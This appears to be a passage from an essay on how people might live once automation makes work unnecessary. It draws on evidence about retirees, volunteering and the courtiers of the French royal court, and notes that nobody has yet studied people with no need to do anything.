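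Mental decline could well carry over to such a future if lack of practice causes it. It might also be one of the easier problems to solve, because learning a language or playing chess exercises the mind whether or not anybody needs the result. The benefits of volunteering are less certain to carry over. An hour a week at a food bank may do a retired man good because he helps feed hungry people and they thank him. If robots could fill the shelves just as well, he might feel less useful, even if he still enjoyed the company.

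Most retirees also had a working life first. Many see their leisure as earned, and their habits and friendships date from their working years. The studies provide very little evidence about people who have never been expected to work. Aristocrats are one historical example, and Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes how they lived at the French royal court, drawing on the memoirs of the Duke of Saint-Simon. The courtiers had plays, operas and week-long feasts, but their days were organised mainly around intrigue. They competed for the favour of a king with enormous power over their careers, so their behaviour may have had more to do with him than with leisure.

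None of the groups studied comes close to deep redundancy. A retired woman no longer has a job, but she still has to shop, cook and keep fit, and she has to learn Italian if she wants to speak it. She may also have to help with her grandchildren. Nobody has been able to study people who do not need to do any of these things.
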